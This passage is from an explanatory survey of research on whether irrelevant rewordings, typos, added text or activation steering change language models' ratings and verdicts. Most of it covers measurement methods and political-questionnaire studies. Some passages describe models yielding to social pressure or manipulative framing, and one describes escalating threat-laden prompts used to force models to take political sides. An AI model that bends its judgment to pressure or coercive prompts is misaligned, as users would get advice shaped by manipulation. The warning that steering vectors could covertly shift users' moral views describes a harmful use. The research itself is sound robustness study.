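# Do irrelevant changes alter the judgments of language models?

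## What counts as an irrelevant change, and why it can alter an answer

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for opinions and advice as well as facts. A researcher might ask a model how far it agrees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with the statement "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry," and then ask again with the statement in the passive voice. Both versions describe the same policy, so the rating should stay the same. But *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports that rewordings of this kind shifted the ratings of four small models by an average of roughly half a point to more than a point.

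A judgment is any verdict, recommendation or degree of agreement that a model gives, such as the rating, whether or not the question has a correct answer. A perturbation is a deliberate change made to test whether the judgment moves. It is irrelevant if it gives no reason to judge differently, and it can affect either the text or the numbers inside the model. Many perturbations are relevant. For example, adding "not" to the statement about certificates should change the rating.

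So a good model responds to some changes and ignores others. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) split what people want from a model into invariance (the output should stay the same when a particular thing changes) and dependence (the output should respond). In their example of college admissions, an applicant without the minimum education should get a lower score, but the gender on the form should make no difference. Which requirement applies depends on the question, so before testing models on medical exam questions with the patient's gender altered, they excluded those where biological sex could affect the clinical outcome.

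### Three grades of irrelevance

An empty change is one that nobody thinks bears on the question, such as adding a string of random letters to the end of a prompt about whether a policy is wise, or mentioning an unrelated company. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made empty changes to school arithmetic problems, giving the characters new names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. One of its edits added a remark that the weather had been unusually warm, which gives a model no reason to change its verdict.

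Retellings, which keep the facts but change how they are told, are harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that "I dated my ex" became a story about what "the main person" did. The events stay the same, but a first-person account comes from someone involved in the quarrel, so a careful listener may discount it slightly. The researchers acknowledge that a change in point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or how visible someone's intentions are, and that those things can matter morally. The passive voice is somewhere near the border between empty changes and retellings, because it keeps the policy the same but moves the emphasis from the organizers to the certificate.

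Another kind of change adds a cue to the text. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" reports the opinions of people who may know the narrator. That is perhaps slight evidence, if it is true, but it may also be plain social pressure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their cues mix new moral evidence with its rhetorical presentation. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) sensibly holds that a model may adapt to credible evidence or to what the user needs, but should not yield to social pressure, biased examples or manipulative framing. However, the same sentence can be either evidence or pressure, and a model that has only the text cannot investigate further.

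This grading affects how much a result proves. A model that reverses its verdict after a typo has clearly failed, even if this happens rarely, but a reversal after "everyone says I was wrong" can't be called a failure without an argument.

### Questions without an answer key

Suppose a model gets a sum right, but gets it wrong when the question contains a typo. The sum has a correct answer, so the wrong reply counts towards the model's error rate like any other mistake. If that rate is low, most people will stop worrying.

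We can't dismiss a model's sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the vaccination statement as variation around the right answer. Huang and colleagues note that a rating of agreement has no ground truth, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva make the same point about moral verdicts. If a model agrees with a policy in one wording and disagrees in another, neither reply can be called the wrong one, but we can still check whether the replies are consistent.

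A reversal can do harm even when no answer is correct, because two people with the same quarrel would receive opposite verdicts. The cause would be a difference that neither person would ever cite as a reason and that would never appear as one in the model's answer. People expect judges and doctors to treat like cases alike, even where the law or the medicine is unsettled. For a single idle question, a reversal may do no harm, since both verdicts were permissible.

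Average accuracy can hide changed answers even where an answer key exists. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making small edits that preserve meaning, reports that swapping in easily confused words left the accuracy of every tested model nearly unchanged on a set of multiple-choice questions. Yet around fifty answers changed on each model. The edits made some correct answers wrong and happened to correct others, so the effects cancelled out in the benchmark score. Someone who asks a single question is still affected if an edit changes its answer.

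### How a model arrives at an answer

An irrelevant change can alter an answer because a language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in *Speech and Language Processing*, predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and so on for the rest of the vocabulary. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one, repeating this step until the answer is complete.

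A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelled word, or a French word without its accents, may break into different tokens from the correct one. The model then receives a different sequence, though a reader hardly notices the change.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones and mixes in information from other tokens by taking a weighted average, a step called attention. The lists at each layer are called activations. The model computes them using fixed numbers called parameters, or usually weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of these or more. Training sets the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the context and the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

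Any edit to the text, even an irrelevant one, therefore changes some of the numbers that feed into the answer. No separate stage removes irrelevant material first. Training can make the effect of such material very small, but nothing built into the model guarantees that it is zero. Huang and colleagues located the effect of their rewordings within a model. They ran the model on a reworded statement, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original statement, and checked whether the original rating came back. This worked most reliably in the middle-to-late layers.

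After the last layer the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. To turn scores into probabilities, it raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all possible answers

Researchers can read a judgment straight off these numbers, by comparing the scores for "yes" and "no", or for the digits 1 to 7.

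The program then picks a token, either by always taking the one with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The formula in a University of Washington lecture on language models divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which favors the top-scoring token, while a high one narrows them. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let its customers choose any temperature from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and warned that even at 0 the results would not be fully deterministic. Because of sampling, a model can give contradictory answers to the identical question, so a tester has to know how often that happens before attributing a changed answer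 to the wording. For this reason, Huang and colleagues drew 30 replies to each prompt at temperature 0.8.

### The decision margin

The decision margin is the distance by which a model's score for its preferred answer exceeds its score for the next one. With only two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the margin *m* fixes the probability of the preferred answer:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

If a model favors "agree" by a margin of 0.2, the formula gives "agree" a probability of 0.55. An irrelevant change that shifts the margin by 0.4 toward "disagree" brings it to −0.2, which lowers the probability of "agree" to 0.45 and makes "disagree" the more likely answer. If the margin starts at 4, the same shift brings it to 3.6, and the probability of "agree" only falls from 0.98 to 0.97.

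Under greedy decoding, the model with the margin of 0.2 outputs "agree" every time, just as the model with the margin of 4 does. Their answers look equally stable until something in the prompt changes.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions, or added typing errors, and gave the questions to six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the answers that had been right on the clean text into four groups by the gap between the two most probable options. In all six models, the answers that turned wrong came mostly from the group with the smallest gaps. One question required dividing 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. One model still answered correctly when a few accents were removed, but answered incorrectly when one more word lost its accent, even though the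 numbers in the question were unchanged.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) measures how well the margin predicts failure. On a Qwen model (a Chinese open-weight family), the margin on the original question separated the items that failed after rewording from those that didn't with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding measurements of how far the activations had moved raised this to 0.907. The margin is easy to calculate with access to the model's answer scores, but the push is hard to predict. An attempt to compute it in advance from a single middle layer reached only 0.683.

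When a model's two highest-scoring tokens nearly tie, its output can change even if the prompt stays the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same prompts with greedy decoding and changed only the format in which the computer rounds its numbers. A model of 1.1 billion parameters wrote different text for 59 of 100 math problems. The median margin between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the two versions diverged, against 5.9 at comparable points where they agreed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes the same effect between different graphics processors. One changed token can alter much of the remaining text, because every later token depends on it. In a model of 3 billion parameters, changing the rounding format alone switched the final answer between right and wrong on 19% of the problems. When a model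 writes out its reasoning before a verdict, a near tie anywhere in that reasoning can change the text that follows, so the margin at the verdict is not enough to tell how stable the verdict is.

A push can also have a preferred direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage of text alongside. They counted the margin as positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and found that a straight line described the effect well:

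new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For one model of 7 billion parameters, on questions about which objects a picture shows, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. With these values, a "yes" turns into a "no" if its margin is below about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87 that most people would call fairly confident. A margin of 4 shrinks to 1.15, which lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues trace the shrinkage to attention. Since the attention weights add up to one, extra tokens take weight away from the picture and the question (hence *a* is below 1), and they also shift the answer themselves (hence *b*). This derivation is a first approximation, which assumes that the scores behind the original tokens' weights stay roughly stable.

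All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and in the French test the larger ones lost less accuracy. The arithmetic of the margin applies to any model that chooses among scores, but only tests on the strongest models can show how often their margins are small on questions that matter.

### Steering vectors

Someone with access to a model's internals can change its activations instead of the text. Activations are lists of numbers, and one can add to them while the model runs. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept and can be added to the activations.

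To make a steering vector, researchers usually run the model on two sets of contrasting texts, such as one with feminine and one with masculine language. They average the activations at a chosen layer for each set and subtract one average from the other. They then give the model an unrelated prompt and, at the same layer, add the vector multiplied by a strength, whose sign determines which end of the concept the model is pushed toward. Cyberey and colleagues refine this method by first removing any trace of the concept already in the activations, so that every prompt starts from the same neutral point.

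They also describe irrelevance geometrically, in terms of the model's activations. Suppose a model's prediction of bad credit depends on how far the activations at some layer point in a certain direction. If the gender vector is at right angles to that direction, adding it doesn't change the prediction, so gender is irrelevant to it. Otherwise, adding the gender vector shifts the margin, even though the text of the loan application is unchanged.

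Changing a model's activations does not flip every answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a control experiment in which researchers injected concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 while it answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. This is the result one would expect if the model favored "no" by a wide margin on those questions. At high enough injection strengths, its replies became incoherent and were neither yes nor no.

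A vector can also include differences other than the one it is named for. Two sets of texts that differ in gender may differ in tone or topic, and the subtraction keeps those differences too. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a test for controls that change more than the perspective they are named for, and warns that steering could influence users' moral views without leaving any sign in the prompt.

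## How the stability of a judgment is measured

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions, adds a typo to each one and asks again. If 30 of the verdicts differ, the flip rate is 15%:

flip rate = cases in which the verdict changed ÷ all cases

The calculation requires no answer key or access to the model's internals, so it works on any model and any kind of judgment. But some verdicts would have changed even if the researcher had asked the identical question twice, so the 15% cannot all be attributed to the typos.

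### The noise floor

Take a model that samples its answers and gives one verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict the other 10%. Two runs disagree when one of them gives the common verdict and the other gives the rare one, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This model disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of runs, so a flip rate of 15% after a typo would be no evidence that typos matter. If the possible verdicts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

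noise floor = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Researchers estimate the noise floor by asking the unchanged question several times, and they have to compute it in the same way as the flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who studied quarrels from Reddit, collected three verdicts on each original post and used the most common one as the reference for the edited versions. Voting removes some of the noise. For the model in the example, a vote of three produces the rare verdict only 2.8% of the time. The model's noise floor is 18% between two single runs, about 12% between a single run and a vote of three, and about 5% between two such votes.

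### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip rate registers a change only if it crosses the line between two verdicts. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Its preferred answer is still "yes", so the flip rate is zero. To catch such shifts they compare the answer probabilities before the change (P) and after it (Q) with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD:

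JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. But computing it requires the model's answer probabilities, which testers can't get for closed models such as Claude. It also ignores the order of the answers, so on a scale from 1 to 7 a jump from 1 to 2 counts as much as a jump from 1 to 7. Huang and colleagues therefore compared ratings inside their models using the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that moves by how far along the scale it moves.

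Flips also differ in seriousness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five verdicts, and a change from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears the narrator. They therefore separately counted the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame.

A flip rate also depends on which cases are counted. Huang and colleagues averaged 30 ratings per statement, converted the average to a scale from −1 to 1, and counted a flip only if both versions had a clear leaning, meaning that the 95% confidence interval lay entirely outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1. This reduces the risk of counting sampling noise as a flip, but it also excludes the statements on which the model is closest to neutral, where flips are presumably easiest. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a clear leaning in only slightly more than half of all cases, and its flip rate describes only those cases.

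### Spread

Spread compares many versions of one question:

spread = highest rate of a given answer − lowest rate

If a model agrees with a policy in 80% of its replies to the wording that gets the most agreement and 35% of its replies to the wording that gets the least, the spread is 45 points. Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr (2023) calculated the same gap for accuracy and found that changing only the formatting of prompts moved it by up to 76 points on a single task. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) lists this result among those that led researchers to call for a range of scores instead of a single one. The 76-point change was the worst case on one task, for models that are now long out of date, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

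Spread uses only the two most extreme versions, so it tends to grow as the tester adds more versions, and chance inflates it. Suppose a model's true rate of agreement is exactly 50% for each of ten wordings, and the tester collects 30 replies to each. Sampling noise alone would produce an average spread of about 28 percentage points, compared with about 10 for two wordings. The standard deviation across versions depends less on the extremes, though noise inflates it too.

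Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model's answers change with the wording of a question. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording has the same accuracy as one that gives a different wrong answer each time, though only the first is stable. *POSIX*, a sensitivity index published in 2024, starts from this observation (*POSIX*).

### Normalized entropy

With more than two possible verdicts, one can ask how widely a model's answers scatter when it sees the same question repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 answers per post for 200 posts and calculated

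normalized entropy = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log K

where K is the number of possible verdicts (five in their study) and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The value is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.20, and an even split between two verdicts gives 0.43. On the original posts, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

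Entropy calculated on one wording of a question doesn't measure how a model's judgment changes when the wording does. A model that always blames the narrator in one version and always clears the narrator in the next has an entropy of 0 on both. Small samples also make models look steadier than they are. If a model gives a certain verdict 5% of the time, a sample of 15 answers has a 46% chance of not including it.

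### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and adding irrelevant text changes eight of its answers from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the flip rate is 16%.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, introduced two measures for this situation. For each question they estimate the probability of a correct answer without the added text, and the average probability with it:

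change on a question = average probability correct with added text − probability correct without it

Instability = average size of the change over all questions, ignoring its sign

Worst-tail Degradation = average loss among the K% of questions that lost the most

In the example, the change is −1 on eight questions, +1 on eight and 0 on the other 84. The average change is 0 and Instability is 16%. With K set at 10, the worst ten questions are the eight with a change of −1 and two with no change, so Worst-tail Degradation is 80%. Zhang and colleagues used both measures to test models from 2026 with meaningless text, and found large losses on some questions even when overall accuracy had hardly changed.

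Chance inflates both Instability and Worst-tail Degradation. Instability ignores the sign of each change, so random ups and downs add up instead of cancelling. Worst-tail Degradation selects the questions with the largest drops, including drops due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the added text has no effect, and the tester collects 20 answers per question with the text and 20 without. Instability will be about 13% and Worst-tail Degradation about 28%.

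Zhang and colleagues estimate this error by a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples at random from data already collected. They had 20 answers to each question without added text, and two answers with each of ten added texts. The procedure goes as follows:

1. From the answers without added text, draw one group to play the part of the baseline and ten groups to play the part of the ten added texts.
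2. Compute Instability and Worst-tail Degradation on this imitation experiment, in which the added text has no effect by construction.
3. Repeat many times, average the results, and subtract the averages from the real measurements.

They describe this as a correction for the average noise, which does not make the result an unbiased estimate of the effect. They also checked Worst-tail Degradation by splitting the answers, using one part to find the worst questions and the other to measure how much the results on those questions worsened.

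Both measures can miss changes because they average the change on a question over the added texts. A question on which five texts help and five hurt equally scores 0. A model that already gets almost everything wrong also can't get much worse, as Zhang and colleagues caution about GPT-4.1, which got only 3.8% right on a very hard exam. Both measures also need an answer key. For questions of policy or morals, which have none, Instability could use the probability of a particular verdict instead of the probability of a correct answer. Worst-tail Degradation could not, because nobody could say whether a rise or a fall in that probability was a loss.

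### The paraphrase control

Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary when nothing changes, but not which part of an edit caused a new answer. When a tester swaps a patient's gender, the wording changes too, and the model might have reacted the same way to any change in wording.

Yang and colleagues tested whether changing gender alters models' answers to 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis, after removing those where gender mattered clinically. They swapped all the gendered words in one version of each question, and as a control had GPT-5.2 reword a sentence in another, changing about as many tokens. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the rewording, a difference well within chance. For a 70-billion-parameter version the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and chance would produce a gap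 that large only about 4% of the time. So gender may have had some effect of its own on the larger model, but without the control a tester would have attributed the whole 7.4% to gender.

The control edit has to change as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, harmless rewording flipped 6% of the answers when it changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it changed 60%. In one description, the gender swap changed a single token, and so did the matching control, which turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. Golsefid instead sorts edits into five levels of severity and records the level at which a model's accuracy first drops below 80% of its baseline.

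Yang and colleagues used this control to repeat part of an earlier study, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influenced the treatment advice of language models. Only five of their 120 comparisons on two Llama 3.1 models showed a larger effect than the paraphrases, and all five concerned emotional, exclamatory language on the smaller model. Using repetition alone to measure sampling noise would have been misleading. The effect exceeded that noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of the paraphrases.

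To check that so strict a control could still reveal an effect, Yang and colleagues asked the two models "Is this patient male?" after a gender swap. The answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the paraphrase rate. An effect that large is easy to detect, but the treatment comparisons used only 100 patient descriptions, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. Yang and colleagues interpret their null results as a failure to tell the edit from a paraphrase, which is a weaker claim than that gender has no effect.

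Equal flip rates can also conceal a difference in direction. A paraphrase may push some answers one way and some the other, whereas a gender swap could push nearly all of them the same way. Yang and colleagues tested for this with biographies of professors and nurses, fitting the equation

change in margin = β × direction of the swap + error

The margin here is the model's score for "professor" minus its score for "nurse", and the direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. On Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, so swapping a biography to female consistently lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse". Yet gender swaps flipped the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the margins varied by 15 to 20 units and a shift of half a unit seldom changed which occupation scored higher.

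The control shows whether a change of answer should be attributed to gender or to rewording alone. But a diagnosis that depends on wording is still a problem for the patient, and a flip rate of 14% under harmless paraphrase is arguably a bigger problem than the gender effect the researchers were looking for.

### Splitting the variance

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide all the variation in a model's answers among three sources. Huang and colleagues, who applied the method to political statements, call them purpose sensitivity (the original term is intent sensitivity), articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. The definitions use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

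purpose sensitivity = variance between the average answers to different questions

articulation sensitivity = variance between the average answers to different wordings of one question, averaged over questions

model uncertainty = variance between repeated answers to one wording, averaged over wordings

In an invented example, a model rates two statements, each in two wordings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the tester collects four replies to each wording.

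| Statement | Wording | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |

The average reply is 5.5 for statement A and 2.5 for statement B. Both are 1.5 away from the overall average of 4, so purpose sensitivity is 1.5² = 2.25. The average for each wording is 0.5 away from the average for its statement, so articulation sensitivity is 0.5² = 0.25. The replies to any one wording have a variance of 0.5, which is the model uncertainty. These add up to 3, the variance of all 16 replies. Purpose sensitivity makes up 75% of that variance, articulation sensitivity 8% and model uncertainty 17%.

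Huang and colleagues convert articulation sensitivity into points on the scale by doubling it and taking the square root, which here gives 0.7. After rewording policy statements, they found shifts of half a point to more than a point, calculated this way.

The shares of variance depend on which questions the tester picks. If the statements were less divisive, with averages of 4.5 and 3.5, purpose sensitivity would fall to 0.25 and the share of articulation sensitivity would rise from 8% to 25%, even though the wording would affect the answers exactly as much as before. Comparing models on the same questions, or comparing their raw variances, is safer.

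Kunievsky and Evans gave the same 24 estimation tasks to five Llama and Gemma models, with 12 sets of details and 10 paraphrases per task, and collected 25 replies to each prompt. Differences in what was asked accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. Most of the variation in the small models' answers was noise, which left a smaller share for the question and its phrasing to explain.

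Model uncertainty combines the randomness of sampling, the model's lack of knowledge, and how open the question is. A high value is a defect in arithmetic but may be appropriate for a dilemma. When verdicts are categories rather than numbers, such as granting or refusing a loan, Kunievsky and Evans replace the variance with entropy, which splits into three parts in the same way.

Other papers divide the variation differently. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) separates uncertainty due to paraphrase from uncertainty due to sampling. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which measures political positions, further divides the effect of the prompt into the effects of language, phrasing and the format of the answer options. *Brittlebench* (2026) derives a method for splitting variation by question, prompt and run, but reports a simpler two-part version, so it treats its figure for the prompt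 as an upper bound.

Purpose sensitivity should be measured too, because a stable judgment isn't necessarily a good one. A model that answers 4 to every statement has a flip rate, a spread and an entropy of zero. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test for this sensitivity. They had GPT-5 mini predict labels from tables of data, added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers, and checked whether its accuracy declined. It showed no significant decline on 89 of 138 classification tasks. In a follow-up on the smaller datasets, the model tended to perform worse on clean data in the tasks where noise had made no difference. Khomiakov and Frellsen suspect that in those tasks it relied on shortcuts or memorized associations instead of reading the numbers.

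### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

If a model replies "three" to one wording of a question and "3" to another, its answer has not changed, but a program that searches for the string "3" will record a change. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring. They also object to scoring that doesn't use the model's reply and only compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options.

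In one study, researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the program and Gemini gave similar results.

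This is strong evidence that bad scoring can produce large swings in accuracy. But they also found variation between templates when human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, and on the graduate-level science questions it was 52%. Hua and colleagues count this as high agreement, but it means that for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average would still be steady if gains and losses cancelled out.

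Their templates also varied only the instructions and format, not the questions. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote the questions and tested 23 models, up to GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, where a reply only has to pick the right option, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and rearranging the sentences by 1.6. On a reading test with free replies, part of the drop did come from the scoring. After synonym replacement, GPT-4.1 mini lost 4.5 points when the reply had to match the answer key exactly, but 1.9 points on a score that gives credit for similar meaning.

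So the scoring explains some of the sensitivity, and probably most of the very large swings between formats, but individual answers still change when the scoring is sound. A judgment given as a number from 1 to 7 is hard to misread, but free-form advice is harder to score. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models answer without a fixed format, they used GPT-4.1 mini to sort the replies into five verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 of these replies by hand agreed on only 66% of them, or 89% when they only had to decide whether the advice blamed the narrator. Some of the flips between the five verdicts in such a test will therefore come from disagreements about what the advice meant.

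### Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

All of these measures assume that the change was irrelevant, but the synonym test shows that this assumption can fail. One of its questions asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This removed the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Some of the 7.7 points therefore probably reflect damaged questions. The 1.6 points from rearranged sentences are better evidence of sensitivity, because that edit was designed to keep the words.

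The most direct check is to have people read the rewrites. Huang and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand, and for 239 statements they had only 194 usable passives. Larger studies can check only a sample. Two reviewers read 100 of the nearly 30,000 edited posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study and found the central conflict intact in every one, though 6% failed some other check, for example because a sentence fit awkwardly in the text. Even with no changed conflicts in the sample, the edits could have changed the conflict in up to about 3% of all the posts, or some 900.

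Golsefid automates the check that an edit leaves the problem unchanged. Each edit must keep the original numbers and the correct answer, and for most kinds of edit a model tests whether the new text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is. This test misses additions, since "the patient smokes and has chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", so a second check, in which a model judges whether the problem is still the same, has to catch them. Kunievsky and Evans paraphrased prompts by translating them through a chain of languages and back into English, then filtered the results with GPT-4.1 and had people review them. They concede that shifts in framing or implied assumptions can remain, but argue that these affect all models alike and so should not distort comparisons between them.

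Even careful rewrites can add an implication. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" suggests that they should not request anything else, but the same statement in ordinary word order does not.

A paraphrase used as a control can also change the meaning of the text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a patient reports an intense ache in the arms after sneezing. A long paraphrase, written as the control for an emotional version that changed the text even more, adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", a detail that a doctor might well use. In a test of stability, such a change makes a model look less stable than it is, but in a control it can hide a real effect of gender or style, because that effect has to be larger than the effect of the paraphrase to be noticed.

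## Experiments that reword political statements and survey questions

Political questionnaires are well suited to testing the effect of wording. Each item is a short sentence, no item has a correct answer, and survey researchers have long studied how phrasing affects people. Much of the work on language models uses voting advice applications or the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the site places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Voting advice applications ask people about concrete policies before an election and show them which parties share their views.

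### Forced answers to the Political Compass Test

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, with and without such an instruction. Without it, one small Mistral model picked an answer for 76% of the propositions, but three of the four GPT models never did, and the fourth did so once. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an answer, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

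They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions to pick an answer, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever complied. GPT-3.5 picked an answer at least 81% of the time, while the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once threats were added. If a model takes a side only when pressed, its choice is weak evidence of a political view.

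The wording of the request also affected the answers. Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two most compliant models, with ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". Both models stayed on the libertarian left in every version, but their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the website placed them in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts and disagreed when asked for its view. It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. A proposition counted if even one of the ten answers differed, so these numbers would probably rise with more versions. The models also ran at temperature 0, where a slight change in the probabilities of two nearly tied answers can reverse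 the response.

In a final experiment, the models had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. The majority answer changed from "agree" in the multiple-choice format to "disagree" in the free text on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed the other way. Röttger and colleagues found that the free-text answers were generally more right-wing and libertarian. But if a model tends to agree in one format and disagree in the other, the direction in which its apparent politics shift will depend on which propositions it is given.

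### Statements from voting advice applications

A tendency to agree is easier to detect if the questionnaire also contains the opposite of each statement. Ceron, Falk and colleagues published such a dataset, ProbVAA, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024). It has 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, each with three paraphrases, a version with "not" added, and a version that reverses the meaning without using "not". The researchers gave these to six models under six instructions, swapped the order of the two possible answers, and collected 30 replies to each prompt. They counted a statement as reliable only if the model passed every test on it.

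They measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A consistent respondent should reverse the answer when a statement is negated, which pushes kappa towards −1.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
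|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B answered paraphrased statements as consistently as the students did, but it was far worse at reversing its answer when the meaning was reversed. The two smallest models' answers to negated statements were almost unrelated to their answers to the originals. The students had an advantage, though, because they answered all versions of 50 statements in one questionnaire and could recognize a policy they had already judged, whereas the models saw each version on its own.

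Changing the instructions also changed answers. Llama 2 7B took the same side under all six instructions on only 36% of the statements, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5.

### Six ways to rewrite a sentence

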